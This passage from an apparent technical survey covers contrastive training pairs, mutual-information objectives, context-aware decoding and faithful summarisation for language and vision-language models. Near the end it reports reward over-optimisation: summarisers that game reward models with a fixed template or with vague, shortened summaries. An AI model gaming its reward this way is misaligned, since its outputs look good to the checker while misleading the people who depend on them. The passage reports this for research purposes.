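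IC-VCO came first in all four columns, but its lead is uneven. On LLaVA-Interleave with edited images, about two thirds of its lead over SymMPO comes from BLINK. Many BLINK questions involve several images, so training on two images at once may help the model handle the format as much as it improves perception. On AMBER's questions about relations between objects, IC-VCO scored 70.5, below the untuned model's 74.5 and S-VCO's 79.2. Deng and colleagues suggest that the training set has too few edits of relations, only 828 of 19,453. But S-VCO was trained on the same edits, so the data can't be the whole explanation. Removing the distillation term lowered the overall score by only 0.3 points.

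### Charts: small edits to the plotting code

When a chart is drawn by a program, changing one number in the code can change the answer to a question about the chart and leave everything else in place. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this to build training pairs in *Learning More from Less*. They gave GPT-5 a chart's code, a question and the answer, and told it to alter only the elements that determined the answer. For example, if the question is which of two bars is higher, GPT-5 might shorten the taller one.

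The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 such pairs and compared it with a version that had supervised training on 300,000 chart questions from the same source. The table gives accuracy on CharXiv, a test built from charts in scientific papers, and on ChartQA:

| Training | CharXiv | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 83.0 |
| Supervised, 300,000 questions | 67.4 | 85.3 |
| Supervised, 4,000 original charts | 65.9 | 84.8 |
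| Supervised, both charts of 4,000 pairs | 65.1 | 85.2 |
| Preference training on 4,000 pairs | 68.9 | 87.0 |

Supervised training on 4,000 charts already gave three quarters of the CharXiv gain from 300,000 questions, so the comparison of 4,000 with 300,000 is less dramatic than it looks. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because they use the same charts and answers. Between those rows, preference training added 3.9 points on CharXiv and 1.8 on ChartQA. For two other models, preference training also raised CharXiv accuracy more than training on the 300,000 questions did, although ChartQA accuracy for Qwen3-VL fell slightly below its starting point.

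The default loss in this study isn't symmetric. It trains the model to favour the original answer over the altered one for the original chart, and the original chart over the altered one for the original answer, but never to favour the altered answer. When Bao and colleagues tried S-VCO on the same pairs, the model scored 69.3 on CharXiv and 86.4 on ChartQA, compared with 68.4 and 86.0 without the swapped terms, so symmetry helped a little, if at all. GPT-5's changes have no fixed direction, so "12" may be the original answer for one chart and the altered answer for another. Even without symmetry, this makes it hard to lower the loss by favouring particular answers.

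The choice of pairs mattered more than the choice of loss. Bao and colleagues asked a model to rate how similar the two charts in each pair looked. Training on the less similar half of 10,000 pairs gave 69.3 on CharXiv, while training on the more similar half gave 61.8, barely above the score before training. The vision encoder was frozen, so if it gave two charts nearly the same representation, the rest of the model had little information for telling them apart. But larger differences helped only when they were relevant. In another version of the data, GPT-5 also changed colours and unrelated values. The score after training on all 10,000 pairs fell from 67.1 to 64.6, and training on the most visibly different half left the model worse than before.

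### Pathology: pairing real slides

A whole-slide image is a scan of a tissue section and can contain billions of pixels. Findings such as invasion or necrosis appear as graded patterns across the tissue, and no image editor can convincingly add or remove them. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues pair real slides instead of editing them.

Researchers asked 17 models about metastasis in 129 lymph-node slides, showing them a blank image, the whole slide or the region that experts had marked. Most models gave the same predictions in all three conditions. A correct answer can come from patients or questions seen in training (contamination), from how common each diagnosis is (the prior), or from the slide (evidence). The researchers then built a benchmark, CleanSlide, to separate these three sources.

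To limit contamination, the team split 9,985 slides so that no patient or hospital appears in both training and test data, and removed repeated questions. Published models may still have seen some of the slides elsewhere. The team measured the prior but did not remove it, because doctors legitimately use base rates. A text-only model answered 41% of the four-option questions correctly. The benchmark therefore reports accuracy on all questions, on those that three general models failed by majority vote without the slide, and on those that seven models all failed without it.

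For evidence, the team compares accuracy with the slide, a, and with a blank image, b, on the middle set of questions. Its score is

a × max( 0, (a − b) / (1 − b) )

The best published pathology model, SlideChat, had an accuracy of 44.7% with the slide and 41.0% without it, for a score of 2.8%. The team's own model, PairSlide, had accuracies of 67.4% and 57.8%, for a score of 15.3%. The slide therefore raised PairSlide's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, although the abstract describes the 15.3% score as the gain from image evidence.

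To train PairSlide, Zhang and colleagues paired slides from two patients who had the same type of cancer and were treated at the same hospital, but whose pathology reports record opposite findings. Using the same hospital matters because a model could otherwise tell the slides apart by the signature that each hospital's staining and scanner leave. Their loss, Pair-DPO, compares each answer under the two slides, like the second loss in the bus example. If the model learns only that necrosis is common, the reward of "present" rises under both slides, so the loss doesn't fall.

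The researchers continued training from one supervised model for 2,000 steps in several ways. Sensitivity is the average change in the answer probabilities when one slide replaces the other, on a scale from 0 to 2. Direction is the share of changed answers that moved the right way, with 50% expected by chance:

| Further training | Evidence score | Direction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.6 | 60.5% | 0.084 |
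| Supervised and mDPO | 13.9 | 60.7% | 0.090 |
| Supervised and Pair-DPO | 15.3 | 65.5% | 0.108 |
| mDPO only | 13.9 | 57.7% | 0.067 |
| Pair-DPO only | 16.7 | 64.8% | 0.190 |

For mDPO, the altered input was the same slide with relevant tiles removed. Training on those pairs alone made the model less sensitive to real differences between patients, which fits the worry that models learn to detect the damage to the input. The confidence intervals overlap for both the evidence scores and direction, so the clearest result is the rise in sensitivity, but 0.19 out of 2 is still small. This is partly unavoidable, because a report describes the whole specimen and the finding may not be visible on the one section scanned.

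### When supervised training is enough

Zhang and colleagues also tried their loss on NaturalBench, whose questions each come with two photographs that have different correct answers. They trained eight models on 1,886 pairs. Scoring is strict: a group of two questions about two photographs counts only if all four answers are right. Results for three of the models, in percent, were:

| Training on the pairs | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
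|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 25.3 | 8.4 |
| Supervised only | 38.9 | 32.4 | 18.4 |
| Retrieved image as the negative | 37.4 | 30.1 | 19.3 |
| Comparing answers, as in SymMPO | 37.6 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Comparing with no image, as in S-VCO | 41.0 | 31.3 | 19.5 |
| Pair-DPO | 39.8 | 33.2 | 21.0 |

Ordinary supervised training on both answers accounts for most of the gain. Across the eight models, it added between 5 and 10 points, and Pair-DPO added between 0.1 and 4.3 more. Training that compares answers as SymMPO does performed slightly worse than supervised training on seven of the eight models.

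This looks inconsistent with S-VCO's experiments, where supervised training on both answers made the model worse. Answer length may explain the difference. NaturalBench answers are "yes", "no" or one of two options, so supervised training that raises the probability of "yes" for one photograph also lowers that of "no". When answers are full sentences, training can make "The bus is red" more likely for the red bus without making "The bus is blue" less likely, because the added probability can come from thousands of other sentences.

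### From two inputs to many

A pair tests each answer against one alternative input. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, test it against several at once. The input they vary is a constitution, a short list of written principles such as "be concise", while the user's query x stays fixed. Their method, SAMI, writes a response y_j under each of C constitutions and scores every response under every constitution. It then maximises the average over j of

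½ log[ π(y_j|x, c_j) / mean over k of π(y_k|x, c_j) ] + ½ log[ π(y_j|x, c_j) / mean over k of π(y_j|x, c_k) ]

The first part compares responses under one constitution, and the second compares constitutions for one response. When C = 2, these reduce to the two losses at the start of this section, with β = 1 and no reference model. The second part is a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and responses. For the two bus photographs, this bound equals the 0.28 bits calculated earlier when averaged over the reference model's own answers. *RAGEN-2* uses a similar table of scores to measure input dependence, whereas SAMI trains the model to increase that dependence. The number of scores grows with the square of C, so eight constitutions need 64 scores for each query.

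Unlike training on pairs with checked answers, SAMI works only if the model is already right more often than wrong, because it uses no preference labels and mutual information doesn't measure correctness. If the bus model trained on its own answers to the two photographs, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so training would mostly strengthen the correct link. A model that was right only 40% of the time would get both wrong more than twice as often as it got both right, and training would strengthen the error.

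After three rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat its untuned version in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness queries and 77% on harmlessness queries. GPT-4 judged which response followed the principles better, and the team corrected for length. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model won up to 67% of comparisons on summarisation principles it had not seen in training. Fränken and colleagues warn that optimising the objective too strongly produces gibberish, because strange text can make it very easy to tell which constitution it was written under. They limited this by taking few training steps in the early rounds.

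*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compared SAMI with DPO and supervised training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The SAMI model followed the principles in its input best, but this did not improve the general quality of its answers, on which all three models won between 49% and 51% of their comparisons.

Other work uses mutual information for different purposes. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF and DPO already maximise a bound on the mutual information between the policy and the preferred responses. A model can raise this information while ignoring the prompt. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* uses the mutual information between each prompt and response to adjust the settings of a preference loss.

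### Editing, generating or retrieving the second input

Each way of obtaining the second input has its own costs and typical errors:

| Method | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a similar real image | No image to create, but a new answer to write | Both images may have the same correct answer |
| Generate an image from a caption | One generated image per pair | Background and style change too, and the image may not match its caption |
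| Edit the pixels | About 14 seconds of GPU time per image, plus calls to a planning and checking model | About 9% of attempts fail |
| Edit the code behind a chart | $427 for about 10,000 pairs | Some changes are too small to see |
| Match real records | No image to create, but detailed records are needed | The label may not apply to the part shown |

Editing the plotting code was the most reliable way to make pairs. Bao and colleagues obtained a usable chart from 99.2% of their originals, after up to two retries, and 98 of 100 sampled pairs passed a human check. Replacing GPT-5 with an open 8-billion-parameter model lowered the CharXiv score by 1.3 points. But the method needs the plotting code, which most published charts lack.

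For photographs, every method that Deng and colleagues tested scored higher with edited images than with generated ones, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Part of the gain comes from the text, because the editing process records which words changed and the team could apply the single-image loss to those words alone. Without that restriction, IC-VCO gained about half as much from edited images on LLaVA-Interleave. At 14 seconds each, editing all 21,400 images would take one GPU about 83 hours.

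Retrieving an image to use as a negative takes little work, but its correct answer must differ from the original image's. On NaturalBench, using retrieved images without checking their answers did worse than supervised training on seven of eight models. If the original and retrieved photographs both show a red bus, for example, the loss penalises a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by matching slides on their recorded findings instead of their appearance.

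A model trained with a symmetric loss on edited or generated images could still learn to match the artificial-looking image with the less plausible answer. S-VCO's swapped terms stop the model from rejecting every artificial-looking image, because each one is the right match for its own answer, but they don't prevent this shortcut. If the edits turn yellow bananas blue and never the reverse, the model can get every pair right by matching "blue" with signs of editing, without looking at the colour. Editing in both directions, or re-rendering both images with the same tool, would remove this correlation.

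## Context-aware decoding

A developer can also use an altered input after training, without changing the model's weights. As the model generates text, context-aware decoding (CAD) runs it with and without the supplied context, then boosts the tokens that the context made more likely. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let x be the question or instruction, c the supplied context, such as a document, and y the next token. Every probability also depends on the tokens already written, which the notation leaves out. CAD draws the next token from

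p_CAD(y|c, x) ∝ p(y|c, x) · [ p(y|c, x) / p(y|x) ]^α

The fraction is the factor by which the context multiplies the token's probability, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between context and token. The number α sets the strength of this adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Dividing each token's score by the sum of the scores over the whole vocabulary gives its probability. After choosing a token, the program adds it to both prompts and repeats the calculation.

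Suppose that token A is the document's answer and token B is the answer the model remembers from training. With α = 0.5:

| Token | Probability with context | Probability without | Ratio | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 × √4 = 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.6 × √0.67 = 0.49 | 0.38 |

The document quadruples the probability of A, but ordinary decoding still favours B. CAD with α = 1 raises the probability of A to 0.80.

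Let ℓ be the log-odds of A over B without the context, and g the amount the context adds. Ordinary decoding uses ℓ + g, while CAD uses ℓ + (1 + α)g. CAD therefore enlarges the context's effect and leaves the model's context-free preference unchanged.

CAD can therefore outweigh a response-only preference without removing it. After a response-only bonus of 1 for "red" at β = 0.5, the bus model answers "red" 97% of the time for the red bus, 65% for the blue bus and 88% for a photograph that hides the colour. When CAD uses the photograph that hides the colour as the altered input, with α = 1, the model answers "red" 99% of the time for the red bus and 32% for the blue bus. Accuracy rises from 66% to 84%, and mutual information from 0.13 to 0.45 bits.

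CAD strengthens the context's effect even when that effect is wrong. If a model answered "red" 50% of the time without seeing a bus's colour, but only 20% of the time after seeing that the bus was red, CAD at α = 1 would lower that 20% to 6%.

### Early trials on summaries and conflicting facts

PMI entered summarisation before CAD. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, scored each token of a news summary by

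log p(y|article) − λ log p(y)

where p(y) came from a separate language model that did not see the article. If one model supplied both probabilities, this score would rank tokens exactly as CAD does with λ = α/(1 + α), so α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1/3. At λ = 1, only the ratio matters. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 would then beat one that rises from 0.1 to 0.4, although it is still a very unlikely next word.

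Their method avoids much of this problem by subtracting the second term only when the model is uncertain. In BART, a pretrained summariser, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged 3.1 where invented content began and 2.4 at supported tokens. Using PMI throughout lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, by 3.1%, compared with 1.0% when it was used only at uncertain points. The evidence on factual accuracy was mixed. For a smaller model, one automatic measure rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and another fell from 0.221 to 0.193.

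Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models, with α = 0.5 for news summaries and α = 1 for knowledge conflicts. Their conflict tests included NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a document with another name and counts the new name as correct. The table shows two of the models, with ordinary decoding first and CAD second:

| Test | LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters |
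|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
| NQ-Swap, altered documents | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Natural Questions, original documents | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

LLaMA had only been pretrained, and it often ignored the document. FLAN-T5 had been instruction-tuned and already followed the document most of the time, so CAD had less to correct. The large early gains are therefore a poor guide to how much CAD helps current assistants.

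The summarisation baseline was also fairly weak, because it sampled each token at random from the more likely candidates. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad et al., 2024) found that greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, did better on CNN/Daily Mail. With greedy decoding throughout and Llama 3 70B, CAD slightly lowered factual consistency on CNN/Daily Mail, from 91.4 to 91.0. But it raised the score from 76.7 to 83.9 on TofuEval, which asks for summaries of particular topics in a meeting.

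### When the context and the model's memory agree

CAD has no effect at any α if the context leaves every probability unchanged, but in practice even a document that confirms what the model knows changes the probabilities of other words. Suppose the question is who plays Zooey in a film, and the passage reads "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". In this invented example, the model gives "Rashida" a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.85 with it, while the passage raises "Zooey" from 0.01 to 0.12. At α = 1, the scores are 0.85²/0.90 = 0.80 for "Rashida" and 0.12²/0.01 = 1.44 for "Zooey", so the wrong name scores higher. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports this error in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary sampling and "Zooey Rice" with CAD.

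AdaCAD, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, sets α separately for each token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the context:

α = ½ KL( p_with ‖ m ) + ½ KL( p_without ‖ m )

Here m is the average of the two distributions. Measured in bits, α runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no token in common. They compared the methods on NQ-Swap and on 500 documents rewritten to agree with the model's own answers. Accuracy for Llama 3 70B, in percent, was:

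| Decoding | Documents that conflict with memory | Documents that agree with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage but loses more than half of CAD's gain on conflicts. In the two-token example, the adjustment is small because the divergence between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) is only 0.09 bits. The probability of A rises from 0.40 to 0.44, so B remains more likely.

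Across four models and six question-answering datasets, AdaCAD beat greedy decoding by an average of 2.4 points. About nine tenths of that gain came from NQ-Swap, where every document contains a planted conflict. The average gain on the other five datasets was about 0.3 points. On those five, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.9% with greedy decoding, 62.6% with AdaCAD and 59.2% with CAD, even though CAD's fixed α was tuned for each dataset.

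Other variants use different signals of conflict. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) introduces COIECD, which applies separate formulas to conflicting and non-conflicting tokens. *CoCoA* (2025) combines a divergence measure with two confidence measures, and *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflicts from the model's attention maps.

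### Disagreement does not show which source is right

Swapping the two distributions leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence unchanged. AdaCAD therefore applies the same boost whether the document or the model's memory is correct when the two conflict. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) tested this with questions whose supporting facts they could replace with false ones. When the facts were false, AdaCAD's average α was 0.375 on questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on those it could not, a difference within the margin of error.

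Relying more on the context produced more wrong answers on 267 questions where the supplied facts were false and the model knew the answer. The model answered wrongly 20% of the time with ordinary decoding, 48% with CAD and 70% with AdaCAD. It was right only 11% to 13% of the time under all three, so CAD and AdaCAD mostly turned refusals to answer into errors. When the supplied facts were true, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method in the study. Pham and Tran conclude that a system needs an estimate of how often its documents are right, which cannot be calculated from the two distributions.

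Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task. A summary should report what its source says even if the source is wrong, so boosting the source's influence is reasonable. But someone who asks a factual question usually wants the truth, and a retrieved web page may be wrong.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, try to let the model move in either direction. They write the decoding rules as one family:

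q(y) ∝ p(y|x)^(1−τ) · p(y|c, x)^τ

Setting τ to 0 uses memory alone, τ = 1 is ordinary decoding with the context, and CAD is τ = 1 + α. Their method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), raises τ above 1 when the likeliest token has a higher probability with the context than without it, and lowers τ below 1 otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence sets the size of the change. They tested each model on facts it reliably knew or reliably got wrong. Exact-match accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, was:

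| Decoding | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

CAD did badly even in the first column, where it should help. When the document has already put the right token first, greedy decoding chooses it, so boosting it further changes nothing. CAD improves on greedy decoding only when the document moves the right token up without quite putting it first, as in the example with tokens A and B. Greedy decoding also repeated the document's errors almost every time, so CAD is not the main cause of the low figures in the second column. ARR recovered some of the correct memories, but it lowered the same model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 60.4% to 48.4%.

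### Results on newer models

Much of CAD's loss in these tests came from the form of the answers. CAD also amplifies the context's effect on the token that ends a response, so a small effect on length can become a large one. Jiang and colleagues found that strong settings made Qwen2.5-7B shorten "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", while Llama 3 8B continued past the answer and copied the passage. Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. When both sources were right, giving partial credit for overlapping words raised Qwen's CAD score from 36 to 56, still far below greedy decoding's 91.

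These were base models, without instruction tuning. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues compared methods on six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including four from the Qwen3 family, and CAD did much better. The scores are averages over two datasets whose passages contradict common knowledge and three whose passages are ordinary:

| Decoding | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
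|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Contrast with an unrelated passage | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Contrast with the opposite instruction | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Both contrasts, separate strengths | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The last row shows their own method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD). CAD's altered prompt both removes the passage and rewrites the instruction that tells the model to use it. FCD makes these changes in separate prompts. One keeps the instruction but contains another question's passage, and the other keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it. FCD then adds both differences in log-probability to the original score, weighted by 0.5 for the passage and 1 for the instruction.

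The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted what the model had memorized, so FCD could strongly amplify the instruction's effect with little harm on other passages. On ordinary passages, CAD got wrong 7.1% of the answers that sampling had got right, compared with 3.7% for FCD. Telling the models to follow the passage even if it contradicted their knowledge raised the NQ-Swap score by 3.4 points with no extra computation, and FCD added another 6.5 points.

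### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) applies the same formula to images. The altered input is usually the original image with random noise added, and subtracting its scores should weaken tokens that the model would favor even without a clear image. VCD also has a plausibility cut-off, which by default discards any token whose probability with the intact image is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

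VCD became popular because it raised scores on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that these gains have two other causes. The first is a general shift towards "yes". With noisy images, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answered "no", so subtracting its noisy-image scores for each answer favoured "yes" whatever the question. On one part of POPE, where half the correct answers were "yes", the model said "yes" only 39% of the time. VCD raised this to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already said "yes" 54% of the time, VCD raised this to 63% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

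Yin and colleagues found that a control without contrast did as well as the contrastive method. They changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" was close to that of "no", and accuracy on the first part of the test rose to 89.6%.

The second cause is the cut-off, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. For one question about a phone that was not in the picture, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling would answer wrongly about once in eleven tries. The cut-off removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as likely as "no". On the three GQA subsets of POPE, the cut-off alone gave LLaVA-1.5-7B gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points over ordinary sampling, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for full VCD. The cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gain on two subsets and a little over half on the third.

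Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the critique to image captions and newer models. The percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object, out of 500, was:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
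| Cut-off without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

They also replaced VCD's contrast with random numbers of similar size, and LLaVA's rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The random numbers were small, so this control was close to using the cut-off alone. It shows that the contrast was not needed, not that noise helps.

Measurements inside LLaVA suggest why the contrast fails. When the model wrongly answered "yes" on POPE, VCD pushed it further towards "yes" 96.5% of the time. Even after noise was added to the image, the model's internal state still carried much of the information about whether the object was present. Subtracting the noisy image's scores therefore cancels part of the signal VCD is meant to amplify. Bendre and colleagues measured the internal state of only one model, and noise is only one way to alter an image, so the result does not rule out every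 visual contrast.

The critique does not apply directly to text. Lee and colleagues tried lowering the sampling temperature, which also brings the output closer to greedy decoding. This raised the score on counterfactual passages by only 0.2 points, compared with 7.8 for CAD.

### CAD as the solution to a training problem

The formula for the best policy in RLHF has the same form as CAD. Take the model with its context as the reference, and reward each whole response by how much the context raises its probability:

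r(c, x, y) = log[ p(y|c, x) / p(y|x) ]

Substituting this into the formula gives

π(y|c, x) ∝ p(y|c, x) · [ p(y|c, x) / p(y|x) ]^(1/β)

This is the CAD formula with α = 1/β. A strength of 0.5 corresponds to β = 2. The β of 0.1 that Ko and colleagues use for DPO would correspond to α = 10, far above the strengths in these decoding trials. Jiang and colleagues prove a related result for single tokens: CAD's distribution is the one that minimises

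KL( q ‖ p_with ) − η · KL( q ‖ p_without ),  where α = η/(1 − η)

It stays close to the model's predictions with the context while moving away from those without it.

For whole responses, training and decoding differ in one respect. The trained policy divides by a single sum over all possible responses, while CAD divides by a new sum at every token. Suppose a model describes the red bus in one of three ways, and the photograph has no effect on whether it begins with "It" or "The". With α = β = 1:

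| Response | With photograph | Without | CAD, token by token | Best policy over whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a bus" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "The bus is red" | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| "The bus is blue" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

CAD leaves the first word at even odds because the photograph does not change its probability. It can favour "red" only once the sentence reaches the colour. The whole-response policy begins with "The" more often, because that opening leads to a word that the photograph strongly affects. After "The bus is", the scores for the two colours add up to 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36. CAD divides by this sum, while the whole-response policy keeps it as a factor that makes the opening more likely. Training can therefore teach a model to choose responses that use more of the input. Token-by-token decoding cannot do this, because it scores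 each word without accounting for how the input will affect later ones.

Like SAMI, the log-ratio reward uses no preference labels, so neither version can correct a model that misreads its input.

### Costs and comparisons with preference training

CAD needs two passes through the model for every token, one with the context and one without. When the context is a long document, the prompt without it is much shorter, so reading that prompt adds little computation, but each new token still needs the extra pass. FCD uses three prompts, and Lee and colleagues measured its generation time at 3.1 times that of ordinary sampling. Preference tuning requires computation for training, but the tuned model then needs only one pass per token, so tuning compares more favorably the more a developer uses the model.

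CAD is easier to reverse than preference tuning. Setting α to zero restores the original model at once, while undoing preference tuning means going back to an earlier copy of the weights. A developer can also choose a different α for each request, such as a high value for summarising a contract and zero for answering from unvetted web pages. But CAD requires the probabilities of all candidate tokens, so people who use a commercial model through an interface that returns only text can't apply it.

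*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares decoding directly with preference training on text. Its trials include Context-DPO, which uses DPO to favour answers that follow the supplied document. The table gives exact-match accuracy, in percent, on single-step questions from ConFiQA, whose documents contradict common knowledge, and on SQuAD, whose documents are ordinary:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, ConFiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | Qwen3-8B, SQuAD |
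|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt only | 49.0 | 46.0 | 64.2 | 44.9 |
| CAD | 38.1 | 41.8 | 62.0 | 44.5 |
| COIECD | 60.1 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 55.2 |
| AdaCAD | 48.1 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 45.8 | 63.9 | 44.9 |

For Llama on conflicting documents, preference training scored far higher than every decoding method. It had some advantage, because the same team created both the test (ConFiQA) and the training method (Context-DPO). On ordinary documents, where there was little conflict, preference training made no difference, and the two adaptive decoding methods did better.

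Decoding did better than Context-DPO on Qwen, but Context-DPO stayed within 0.3 points of the untuned model on every measure. The training had probably hardly changed the model, so these results are little evidence of what successful preference training would achieve. CANOE, another training method, reached 86.5% on the same ConFiQA questions with Qwen, well above all three decoding methods.

CAD lowered accuracy on ConFiQA for both models here, but Lee and colleagues found that it raised the average ConFiQA score across their six models from 63.1 to 66.6. They chose CAD's strength on separate development questions and gave partial credit for overlapping words, and either choice could explain some of the difference.

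## Summarisation trials: keeping summaries tied to the source

A faithful summary contains only what its source supports. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) gives the example of a medical record for a man who receives antibiotics for pneumonia. A summary that names the drug as amoxicillin may well be true, since doctors often prescribe it, but it is unfaithful because the record doesn't name the drug. Context-aware decoding is designed to prevent such additions while the model is generating text. The methods below change the training instead.

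### An over-optimised summariser

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF with PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size.

The team then varied the KL penalty to see how far they could optimise a policy against an earlier version of the reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

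The paper prints eight summaries from a heavily over-optimised policy. The posts cover unrelated topics, including a broken fridge, old scars and a roommate's rent, but the summaries follow one template. All eight contain "negatively effecting", "dumbass" and a misspelt "thoughtwise". Six mention an attempted compromise, though none of the human-written summaries do. The fridge summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

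Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still reflect the rough gist of each post. The policy still used its input, but mainly to fill gaps in a fixed text. A retrieval test like the one in *RAGEN-2* might well miss this problem, because the word "fridge" is enough to identify the post. Even the gist is unreliable. In one human-written summary, a girlfriend hides her own activity on social networks, while in the policy's version she is snooping.

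The reward models could detect some changes in meaning. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time, although some reversals may be implausible even without the post. A reward model can evidently judge ordinary summaries well and still give high scores to text unlike anything in its training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that tuning the strength of the KL penalty helped with over-optimisation, but less than correcting the reward model as the policy changed.

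Ordinary preference tuning may also reduce faithfulness. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the same kind of Reddit posts, using AlignScore, a trained metric of how well a source supports a summary. The supervised model scored 89.2, the model tuned with DPO on human preferences 88.1, and the model tuned with PPO 83.1. However, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the tuned summaries in that study as more accurate than the supervised ones. The direction of the effect is uncertain because the two teams used different models and AlignScore may not match human judgements.

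### Rewarding entailment

A source entails a summary if everything in the summary follows from the source. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, replaced the human-preference reward with a classifier's estimate of this. For article x and summary y, the policy maximises the average of

(1 − α) · log P(entailed | x, y) − α · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

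This is the RLHF objective with β = α/(1 − α), so the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(entailed | x, y)^((1 − α)/α)

At α = 0.1 the exponent is 9, and a summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 gains a factor of about 200 over one with 0.5. At α = 0.2 the exponent is 4 and the factor is about 10.

This reward depends on the article, but a policy could earn it while hardly using the article, because almost every news article entails a summary like "Something happened". Only the KL penalty discourages such summaries, and it did not always succeed. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to about half the length of the references.

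Larger models' summaries kept their length better but became vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

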